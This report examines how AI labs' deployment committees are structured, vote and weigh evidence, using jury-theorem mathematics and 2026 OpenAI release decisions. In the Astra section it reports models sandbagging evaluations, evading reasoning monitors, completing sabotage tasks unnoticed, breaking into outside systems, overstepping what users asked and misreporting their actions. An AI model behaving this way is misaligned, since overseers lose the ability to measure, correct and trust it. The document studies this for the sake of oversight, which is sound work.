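# How AI Labs' Deployment Committees Should Vote, Deliberate and Record Dissent

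## What an AI lab's deployment committee decides and who holds the power

A deployment committee is a group inside an AI company, or on its board of directors, that advises on, approves or can stop the release of a new AI model. This report mainly concerns the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as labs. They are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and a handful of others. Before such a model reaches customers, staff measure what it can do and engineers build safeguards around it. Someone then reviews the results and decides whether to release the model as proposed or hold it until something changes, which may mean more tests, a stronger safeguard or fewer users.

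AI labs have written a lot about their tests and protections but very little about the people who weigh them. Almost no lab publishes votes or minutes, so much of the evidence on how a deployment committee should deliberate, vote and keep records has to come from other bodies, such as juries and the central bank committees that set interest rates. The labs do disclose their formal rules on which questions go to the committee, who sits on it and who can overrule it. This report covers those rules first because advice on voting is of little use to a committee if its vote isn't binding.

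### Three judgments behind one verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and accelerating AI research.

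OpenAI's internal deployment committee, the Safety Advisory Group, must first judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers, compare the scores with levels they fixed beforehand, and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attack exercises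 by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

OpenAI wants a judgment based on "the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, and not on scores alone. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw a capability out. A model might also sandbag, that is, perform worse in tests than it would in real use. If it does, OpenAI plans to test in a way that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

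Staff next write a Safeguards Report for any model over a threshold. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, the known limits of the information, and an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI distinguishes harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts on its own against its developers' intentions. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figure for how low the overall risk must be. The group may recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or narrower conditions of release. OpenAI wants those proposals to be as targeted and "non-disruptive"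 as possible. This sensibly guards against needless delay, but it also slightly favors conditional release over a hold.

The last judgment, whether the residual risk is acceptable, differs from the other two because it is partly a choice about values, which even a correct estimate of the risk can't settle. Two members may both put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether the model's benefits justify it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept it.

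A release may also face a second, lower bar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Under the framework, OpenAI adds safety margins when it decides whether to accept a risk. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company also commits to writing down why it finds the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Recording those conditions is more valuable than recording the reasons because it gives a later reader something definite to check.

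The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and remains more protective than the other developer. A committee could therefore properly reach different verdicts on the same model and test results as competitors' releases change.

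### Who advises, who decides and who can reverse at OpenAI

In a deployment decision, one person or group advises, another decides, and a third may review the decision afterwards. OpenAI assigns these roles in the roughly one-page Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework.

The advisers are the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or a designated person, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The appendix doesn't set a number of members, a quorum or a voting rule, and leaves decisions to the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The members may well vote, but the framework doesn't require the chair to hold a vote, so it allows one person's judgment to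 become the group's recommendation.

That recommendation goes to the chief executive or their delegate, who makes "all final decisions", including whether to release or hold. OpenAI also specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging discussion.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. It makes one identifiable person answerable for the outcome, whereas a committee can make responsibility unclear. It lets the company act quickly when a danger appears, and the appendix provides a fast track for doing so. The chief executive can also hold back a model that the advisers would have released. The problem is the combination of powers, because a chief executive who wants a release also picks the advisers, decides each year whether they stay, and need not wait for them. Delay is often an advisory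 body's only leverage, and the filibuster clause removes it. It is unknown whether any member has ever softened a recommendation with reappointment in mind, but the rules do nothing to prevent it.

The group has some power. It reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, so it influences what the tests look for. It can send staff back for a deep dive. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers agents that only OpenAI's employees use, if they are a large enough advance, and updates that turn out much more capable than expected. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, and so determines whether there will be a formal review.

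The board of directors can review the final decision. Its Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes", can examine decisions and can require reports from leadership, but only the board may, where necessary, reverse a decision or order a different course. The appendix does not require either of them to act before a release. If a model runs only on OpenAI's servers, the board can still cut off access after release, but it cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

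The committee's membership and stated role have changed since its creation in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman therefore sat on a committee meant to advise the board on his own company's safety decisions, until he left it that September. According to OpenAI, the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for the 2024 release of its o1 model and were to receive regular reports on later models. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee's task as oversight of major model releases. Zico Kolter now chairs it. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board the committee sits, described the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company,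 OpenAI Group PBC.

In the EU, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models there, also oversees systemic risk. But for details of who decides on a deployment, the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers back to Appendix B, which leaves the decision with the chief executive.

All of these people depend on the staff who write the reports. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Some of the evidence may in future come from outsiders. In November 2026 the company began hosting assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, under a pilot it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

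### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other labs fill the same three roles differently, at least in the versions of their policies that were in force during 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the deployment decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They received the reports on capabilities and safeguards and made the final determination on both. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the underlying report before release with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect members of its board. The board and the Trust therefore received the papers in advance, which OpenAI's appendix does not guarantee, but had no formal vote on the release. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with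 the Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these roles may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific about who decides. A model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" had found its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) adequate. Google named several internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability, but did not specify which one made the final decision.

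Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of the same month, staff made a recommendation and the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. In the recommendation, staff had to argue, among other things, that the model's marginal benefits outweighed any residual risk. The framework thus openly treats the decision to accept risk as a trade-off, which the other labs' documents tend to leave implicit.

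In the three policies that specify who decides, one or more executives do. A committee that only advises them can improve the outcome by informing them or by making it awkward to disregard what it has told them, but it cannot outvote them.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require labs to have a process for deployment decisions, without prescribing its form. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that these reviews happen.

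The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers companies' internal organisation in more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to determining whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they proceed, defining who is responsible for overseeing and managing those risks at each level of the company, and giving those people adequate resources. OpenAI assigned oversight to its Irish board to meet the commitment on responsibility. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

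None of the three requires a vote or sets a quota (the number of votes a release would need). A lab whose chief executive decides alone after reading a memo can comply if it has described that procedure and follows it.

### Astra, August and September 2026

In late summer 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to a model at the Critical threshold for the first time. During a recent cybersecurity evaluation, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

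On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still under development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, doubt was enough to trigger restrictions. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards.

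Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The post also includes a small decision rule of a kind the Preparedness Framework lacks. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are to pause the activity. OpenAI has published no rule for releasing a whole model that is as definite about who decides, by what deadline, and what happens if they are in doubt.

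OpenAI had not finished updating its framework when it designated Astra as Critical. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, so OpenAI used the existing thresholds when it announced the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. On a newer internal version of the test, with 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, it had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it had also broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

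In the same post, OpenAI gave its second judgment, that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor went after off-limits systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. These large improvements do not by themselves show that the remaining risk is small enough, and the April 2025 framework has no worked-out Critical standard to compare them with. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. OpenAI set out what safeguards at this level must achieve in the same post in which it found that Astra's achieved it, so as far as the public can tell, whoever made the judgment was setting the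 standard and assessing the model against it at about the same time.

OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI's launch notice, *Safety overview* (2026), acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed it to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI countered that Astra was generally less likely to break safety restrictions, and that the evidence came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade. That is a fair argument, but it still left a risk that somebody had to accept.

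OpenAI writes "we" throughout its posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September and names no person or committee. If the company followed Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, but this is an inference from the rules. The posts omit whether the group recommended release, whether its members agreed, whether the chair had to settle a disagreement, and whether the Safety and Security Committee looked at the case before or after launch.

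OpenAI's next decision, confirmed on 28 September, was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how well it reported its own actions.

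OpenAI held back a finished flagship model weeks before its launch, which is good evidence that a hold is a real possibility there. It is weaker evidence about the committee's role. Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't show that Jain or the Safety Advisory Group made it. The stated reasons, deception and overstepping, also fit the Preparedness Framework only loosely. They are not among the three capabilities the framework tracks, but under it they weaken the case that a dangerous model is under control. The group may have found that case insufficient and recommended a hold. The safety staff or the chief executive may just as easily have stopped the model before anyone made a formal recommendation.

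## Why members who share evidence err together

A chief executive who asks a deployment committee for advice, as OpenAI's rules provide, hopes that several people will judge better than one. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave the first mathematical argument for this, covering any group that chooses between two options, such as release and hold, by majority vote. But the argument works only if members err independently, and people who read the same test reports mostly don't.

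### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem has two premises. One concerns competence, the probability that a single member's verdict is correct: every member has the same competence, p, and it is greater than one half. The other is independence: learning that one member is right does not change the chance that another is right. Given both, a majority of an odd number of members, n, is correct with probability

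P(n) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a committee of three, 84% in a committee of five and 90% in a committee of nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the probability that most of them come up correct rises towards 100%.

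This reasoning assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. That is true of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, more or less, of how well its safeguards work. Whether the residual risk is acceptable is partly a choice about values, so the theorem is less useful there.

The premise of equal competence also matters. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time serves on a committee with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than the average member (70%) but worse than the expert. A lab that could identify its best judge might do better to ask that person alone. It usually can't, because it makes few release decisions and severe harm is rare, so nobody builds much track record.

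### One body of evidence

Independence is the weaker premise. Votes are correlated whenever members react to the same thing, so neither a secret ballot nor a ban on discussion makes them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to one another. If published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, or if the economists all rely on the same mistaken theory of credit markets, most of them will get the answer wrong together.

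Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. In their model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. The ideal reading of that evidence is the verdict a perfectly competent observer would reach from it. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal reading, and once the evidence is fixed, jurors do so independently of one another. But the ideal reading may itself be wrong, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

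Dietrich and List proved that as a jury whose members share the same evidence grows, its majority becomes certain to match the ideal reading of that evidence. The majority of a large jury is therefore correct only as often as the evidence is not misleading. Voting cancels out members' separate mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't correct faults in the evidence itself. Dietrich and List argue that their model fits most real juries and many expert panels. It also fits a deployment committee whose members all work from the same Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report.

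### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation is this report's own. Suppose that a lab's reports on a model are sound with probability 0.9, which means that an ideal reader would reach the correct verdict from them. When the reports are sound, each member reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time. When they mislead, a member who reads them well gets the wrong answer, so each member is right only 20% of the time. Over many decisions, one member is right with probability

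0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

By Condorcet's formula, nine independent members of that competence would be right 94% of the time. For nine members who share the reports, the formula has to be applied twice. When the reports are sound, the majority is right 98% of the time, and when they mislead, 2% of the time. Overall that makes

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.88.

| Members | Majority correct, independent members | Majority correct, shared reports |
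|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 89% | 85% |
| 7 | 92% | 87% |
| 9 | 94% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

In this example, seven independent members would do better than any number of members who share one set of reports, even though the correlation between any two sharing members' being right is only 0.17.

Agreement is also much weaker evidence than it appears. If nine independent members with a competence of 0.74 all agreed, they would be wrong about one time in 12,000. When the nine who share reports all agree, they are wrong one time in ten. A six-to-three majority is almost as reliable, and is right 89% of the time, because once a clear majority has formed, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the reports.

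Dietrich and List conclude that if a court treats guilt as proven beyond reasonable doubt only when its probability exceeds some level, such as 95%, the shared evidence may be too weak for any vote to justify a conviction, even a unanimous vote by a jury of ten million. The same limit applies to releases. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being too dangerous to release before anyone reads the reports. A unanimous vote for release would lower that chance to 1.2%, whether the committee had nine members or nine thousand. A lab that tolerates a chance of at most 1% could not justify the release by any vote on those reports.

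The example also suggests that a lab should put its effort into better testing rather than into adding or training members. Adding members to the committee of nine would raise its accuracy by less than two percentage points, however many joined. Training the nine to read sound reports correctly 90% of the time, instead of 80%, would help about as much. If better testing made the reports sound 95% of the time, the same committee would be right 93% of the time.

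### Why the two premises conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between two premises of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence, and concludes that they are almost never justified together. If we hold fixed everything members have in common, including the particular set of reports they read, their votes may well be independent. But some sets of reports are misleading, and members who read those are wrong more often than right. Averaged over all cases, sound and misleading, members are competent but their errors are correlated. In the worked example, members are right 74% of the time across all cases, but only 20% of the time in the bad ones, and their errors are independent only within a given case.

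This is a serious objection to anyone who cites Condorcet in favour of large committees. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept it and replace both premises. Votes need to be independent only given the problem, meaning the correct answer and everything that influences more than one voter. Voters need not be competent on every problem, as long as easy problems are at least as common as correspondingly hard ones. For example, problems on which voters are right 80% of the time must be at least as common as those on which they are right 20% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of rates that adds up to 100%. Under these premises a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one, but even a huge group is fallible. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which voters do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance.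 If economic advisers face easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, a majority of them will be right at most 80% of the time, however many advisers there are.

Krishna Ladha had reached a related result in 1993 by assuming that voters are interchangeable, meaning that any set of them is as likely to be right as any other set of the same size. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti then lets one treat each case as having a degree of ease, the probability that a voter gets it right, with voters erring independently once the ease is fixed. Ladha showed that the majority beats a single voter if the ease follows one of several distributions that lean above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this to every distribution that leans in the way they require. They also correct a detail, because in some cases, such as when voters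 are always right, the majority can only equal the single voter. Correlated errors therefore make a vote less valuable, but not worthless.

The replacement theorem is more believable than Condorcet's, but a deployment committee cannot assume that its premise about easy problems holds. Many new models are modest improvements on old ones, and the evidence about them is probably adequate. But a committee is most useful in the hard cases, when a model is close to a threshold. If newer models are also better at hiding what they can do, the share of misleading reports will grow, and the committee's past success will overstate how well it judges the next model.

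### When a larger committee does worse

Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example of what happens when the premise fails. Half of all problems are easy, and each voter is right about them 99% of the time. The other half are slightly misleading, and each voter is right about them 49% of the time. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time. A very large group is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the others, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The loss is tiny for a body the size of a deployment committee. By this report's own calculation, nine members would be right 73.8% of the time, which is still slightly worse than one member deciding alone.

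Even the first members a committee adds can make it less reliable. Kaniovski (2010), cited in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, analysed how a group's reliability depends on the pattern of dependence among its voters. In an example calculated for this report, three members each judge the same 100 models. All three are right about 52 of them, exactly two about 16, exactly one about 22, and none about 10. If the members are right equally often, each is right 70 times, but the majority is right only 68 times. This happens because, when the members disagree, the one in the minority is right more often than the other two but is outvoted.

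The correlation between any two of these members is about 0.4. In the simplest model, where dependence runs only between pairs of members and there is no extra three-way effect, moving from one member to three changes the accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For competent members, the enlargement therefore helps if the correlation is below one third and hurts if it is above. That boundary is specific to the model. In the worked example with shared reports, every added pair of members helped a little. So a measured correlation cannot by itself settle whether a committee should grow, and a lab would also need to know how often the lone dissenter turns out to be right.

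### Counting members by what they add

Members may also give estimates, such as the probability that a model will help someone carry out an attack, and the committee may average them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For estimates that are all equally precise and equally correlated, that smaller number is

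effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A committee's effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average estimate would have the same error variance as the committee's average. Variance measures how widely estimates scatter. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, that variance is larger, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

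Nine members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent members. Ninety would count as just under 2, which is the limit (1/ρ) however many members the lab adds. Halving the correlation to 0.25 would make the original nine count as 3. Recruiting people who err differently is therefore much more useful than enlarging the committee.

The formula has two limits for a committee. It measures scatter, so it misses any bias that is the same in every case. If all nine members always put the risk five percentage points too low, their average will be five points too low as well, and the correlation between their errors will not show it. The effective number also doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. In the worked example, nine members have an effective number of 3.8, but their majority is right about as often as that of five independent members.

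### What members of a lab's committee have in common

In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish influences that carry evidence about the truth, such as fingerprints, from those that do not, such as the temperature of the courtroom. Either kind correlates people's opinions if it reaches more than one of them. A bad night's sleep affects only one member, so the others can outvote any mistake it causes.

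At a lab, the main evidence members share is the test results. If no test covers a capability, no member will see a result for it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models that guide testing, so an attack route its members overlooked at that stage will probably be missing from the reports they later judge.

The model under test can mislead the whole committee too. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information into its reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The natural interpretation is that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support it. But if the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, a model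 that reveals less would also draw fewer flags. Every committee member would then be relying on the same reassuring number, so having nine members review it would be no safer than having one.

Errors of this kind mostly favour release. A test that finds a dangerous capability nearly proves that it exists, while a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Dietrich and List allow for this by letting the probability that evidence is sound depend on whether the defendant is guilty. Likewise, a committee may be very good at recognising safe models but have a low limit on the share of dangerous ones it can catch. The worked example leaves out this difference by using a single figure of 90%.

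Members also share influences that have nothing to do with whether the model is safe. They work for the company that wants to launch it, and any who own its shares stand to gain if the launch succeeds. Many have had the same technical training, read the same papers and learned the same account of how models fail. Social pressure in the meeting makes their verdicts more correlated. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a small shared leaning in how members resolve doubtful points is enough to push their verdicts the same way.

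Without published votes, outsiders can't measure how strongly committee members' errors are correlated. Crowds of human forecasters offer a rough comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research in which correlations between their errors typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula, nine such forecasters are equivalent to between 2.6 and 5 independent ones. Colleagues who read the same reports for the same employer probably have more strongly correlated errors than strangers in a crowd, which would put a committee of nine towards the bottom of that range or below it.

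### AI reviewers

A lab could try to add independent judgment cheaply by having several AI models review the evidence. AI systems already help produce that evidence. OpenAI, for instance, used its latest automated attackers to test Astra's resistance to misuse. Researchers can measure shared errors much more easily in AI models than in people, because they can run the models on thousands of questions with known answers.

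*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. This overrating was stronger between models from the same company, which is a reason for a lab not to rely on its own models to check one another.

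Using a panel of judges does not remove shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to an effective number of about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors. A rough estimate of the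 effective number for the human annotators was between 4 and 6, about twice that of the models.

Newer models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about the safety of responses, the correlation was 0.60, and the average judge was right 71% of the time and the majority vote 68%. With only 300 pairs of responses in that comparison, the three-point gap may be due to chance, but the vote clearly brought no great benefit.

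Hossain and colleagues also tried adding five smaller, less accurate models to six leading ones. On the safety data, this raised the effective number from about 2 to about 3 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. On the general benchmark, the panel of eleven did better than the six leading models but worse than the three from different companies. Weak reviewers can thus improve a panel if their mistakes are different enough, though a lab would have to check this on cases where it knows the answer.

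The same pattern appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, several times the usual figure for people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

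None of these experiments had models review a real release, and Kohli cautions that correlations may differ on open-ended work. But similar models are unlikely to err independently on a safety review. If three AI reviews of a Safeguards Report are all favourable, a committee should treat them as little more than one review. It should be even more careful if its human members have also formed their views from AI-written summaries, since the people and the models would then share mistakes.

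### Separate evidence, and what it costs

Discussion gives committee members more knowledge but makes their errors less independent. On the classical view, this trade-off between competence and independence has no general solution. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem removes the difficulty because it treats discussion as part of the problem the group faces. The only question is then whether discussion makes voters more likely to be right about that problem.

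This is mathematically correct, but the shared mistakes remain as a larger share of hard problems, which lowers the maximum accuracy the group can reach. In practice, whether discussion can correct these mistakes depends on what members know before the meeting. If one of them knows that a test was faulty and says so, a misleading case becomes easy for everybody. If all of them have read only the same two reports, discussion may correct some misreadings, but it cannot uncover a fault that none of them could have noticed.

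Giving members different evidence can help more. Suppose, with the earlier invented figures, that the nine members split into three groups of three. Each group has its own tests, which are sound 90% of the time independently of the others, and each group's majority counts as one vote. By this report's own calculation, the committee is then right 91% of the time, which is more than any number of members could achieve with one set of reports. But separate testing requires more money and staff. If splitting the budget left each group with tests that were sound only 85% of the time, the committee would be right 87% of the time, slightly less than the 88% that the nine achieve with one set of reports.

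A lab should seek a second line of evidence only if it is nearly as good as the first and likely to fail for different reasons. Outside assessors, such as those OpenAI began to host in November 2026, could provide this evidence if they design their own tests. If they mainly rerun or review the company's tests, they only add more people reading the same evidence. A model that can underperform without being detected might deceive both teams, so at least one of them should use methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation.

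## How many votes should be needed to release a model

A simple majority suits a committee whose two possible mistakes are equally bad. A deployment committee's mistakes are unequal, because holding back a safe model loses some weeks of use and revenue, while releasing an unsafe one may kill people. The share of votes needed for release should depend on how much worse the second mistake is, how likely the model was to be safe before anyone voted, and how well the members judge.

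### A threshold from unequal costs

Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model now instead of holding it, L the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and u the probability that the model is unsafe. If a hold counts as zero, a release is worth (1 − u)B − uL on average. That is positive only if

u < B / (B + L).

The odds that the model is safe must be better than L to B. If the loss (L) is 99 times the benefit (B), the odds must be better than 99 to 1, which means the chance that the model is unsafe must be below 1%.

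B is easy to overstate. A hold seldom cancels a model, so B is only the value of having the model during the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs the company and its customers $300 million, and that an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of causing $300 billion of damage. L is then $30 billion, about 100 times B. If the delay were a week instead of a month, the required odds would rise above 400 to 1. A committee therefore needs much less evidence of danger to justify a short hold than a long one.

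The ratio of L to B is partly a choice about values, so whoever is responsible for the company's risks should set it before the committee considers a particular model. The members can then vote on whether the model meets it.

### From the threshold to a quota

Each vote is a piece of evidence. If members err independently and each has competence p, a vote for release multiplies the odds that the model is safe by p/(1 − p), and a vote to hold divides them by the same amount. When k of n members vote for release,

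odds after the vote = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

The right quota is the smallest k that lifts the odds above L/B.

For example, a committee might have nine independent members with a competence of 0.8, prior odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe, and a loss from releasing an unsafe model that is 99 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Release is then justified only if the odds of safety exceed 99 to 1. Each vote for release multiplies the odds by four, and each vote against divides them by four. A five to four vote for release gives odds of 36 to 1, which is too low, but a six to three vote gives 576 to 1, so six votes are enough. The table, calculated for this report, compares the possible quotas if members vote honestly.

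| Votes required, of nine | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.69B |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.79B |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% | 0.66B |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% | 0.39B |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% | 0.12B |

Under the formula, a committee of any size should release the model if votes for release exceed votes for hold by a set number. In this example that number is three, so 4 to 1, 6 to 3 and 12 to 9 would each be enough. A rule that requires a fixed fraction, such as two thirds, becomes too strict as the committee grows.

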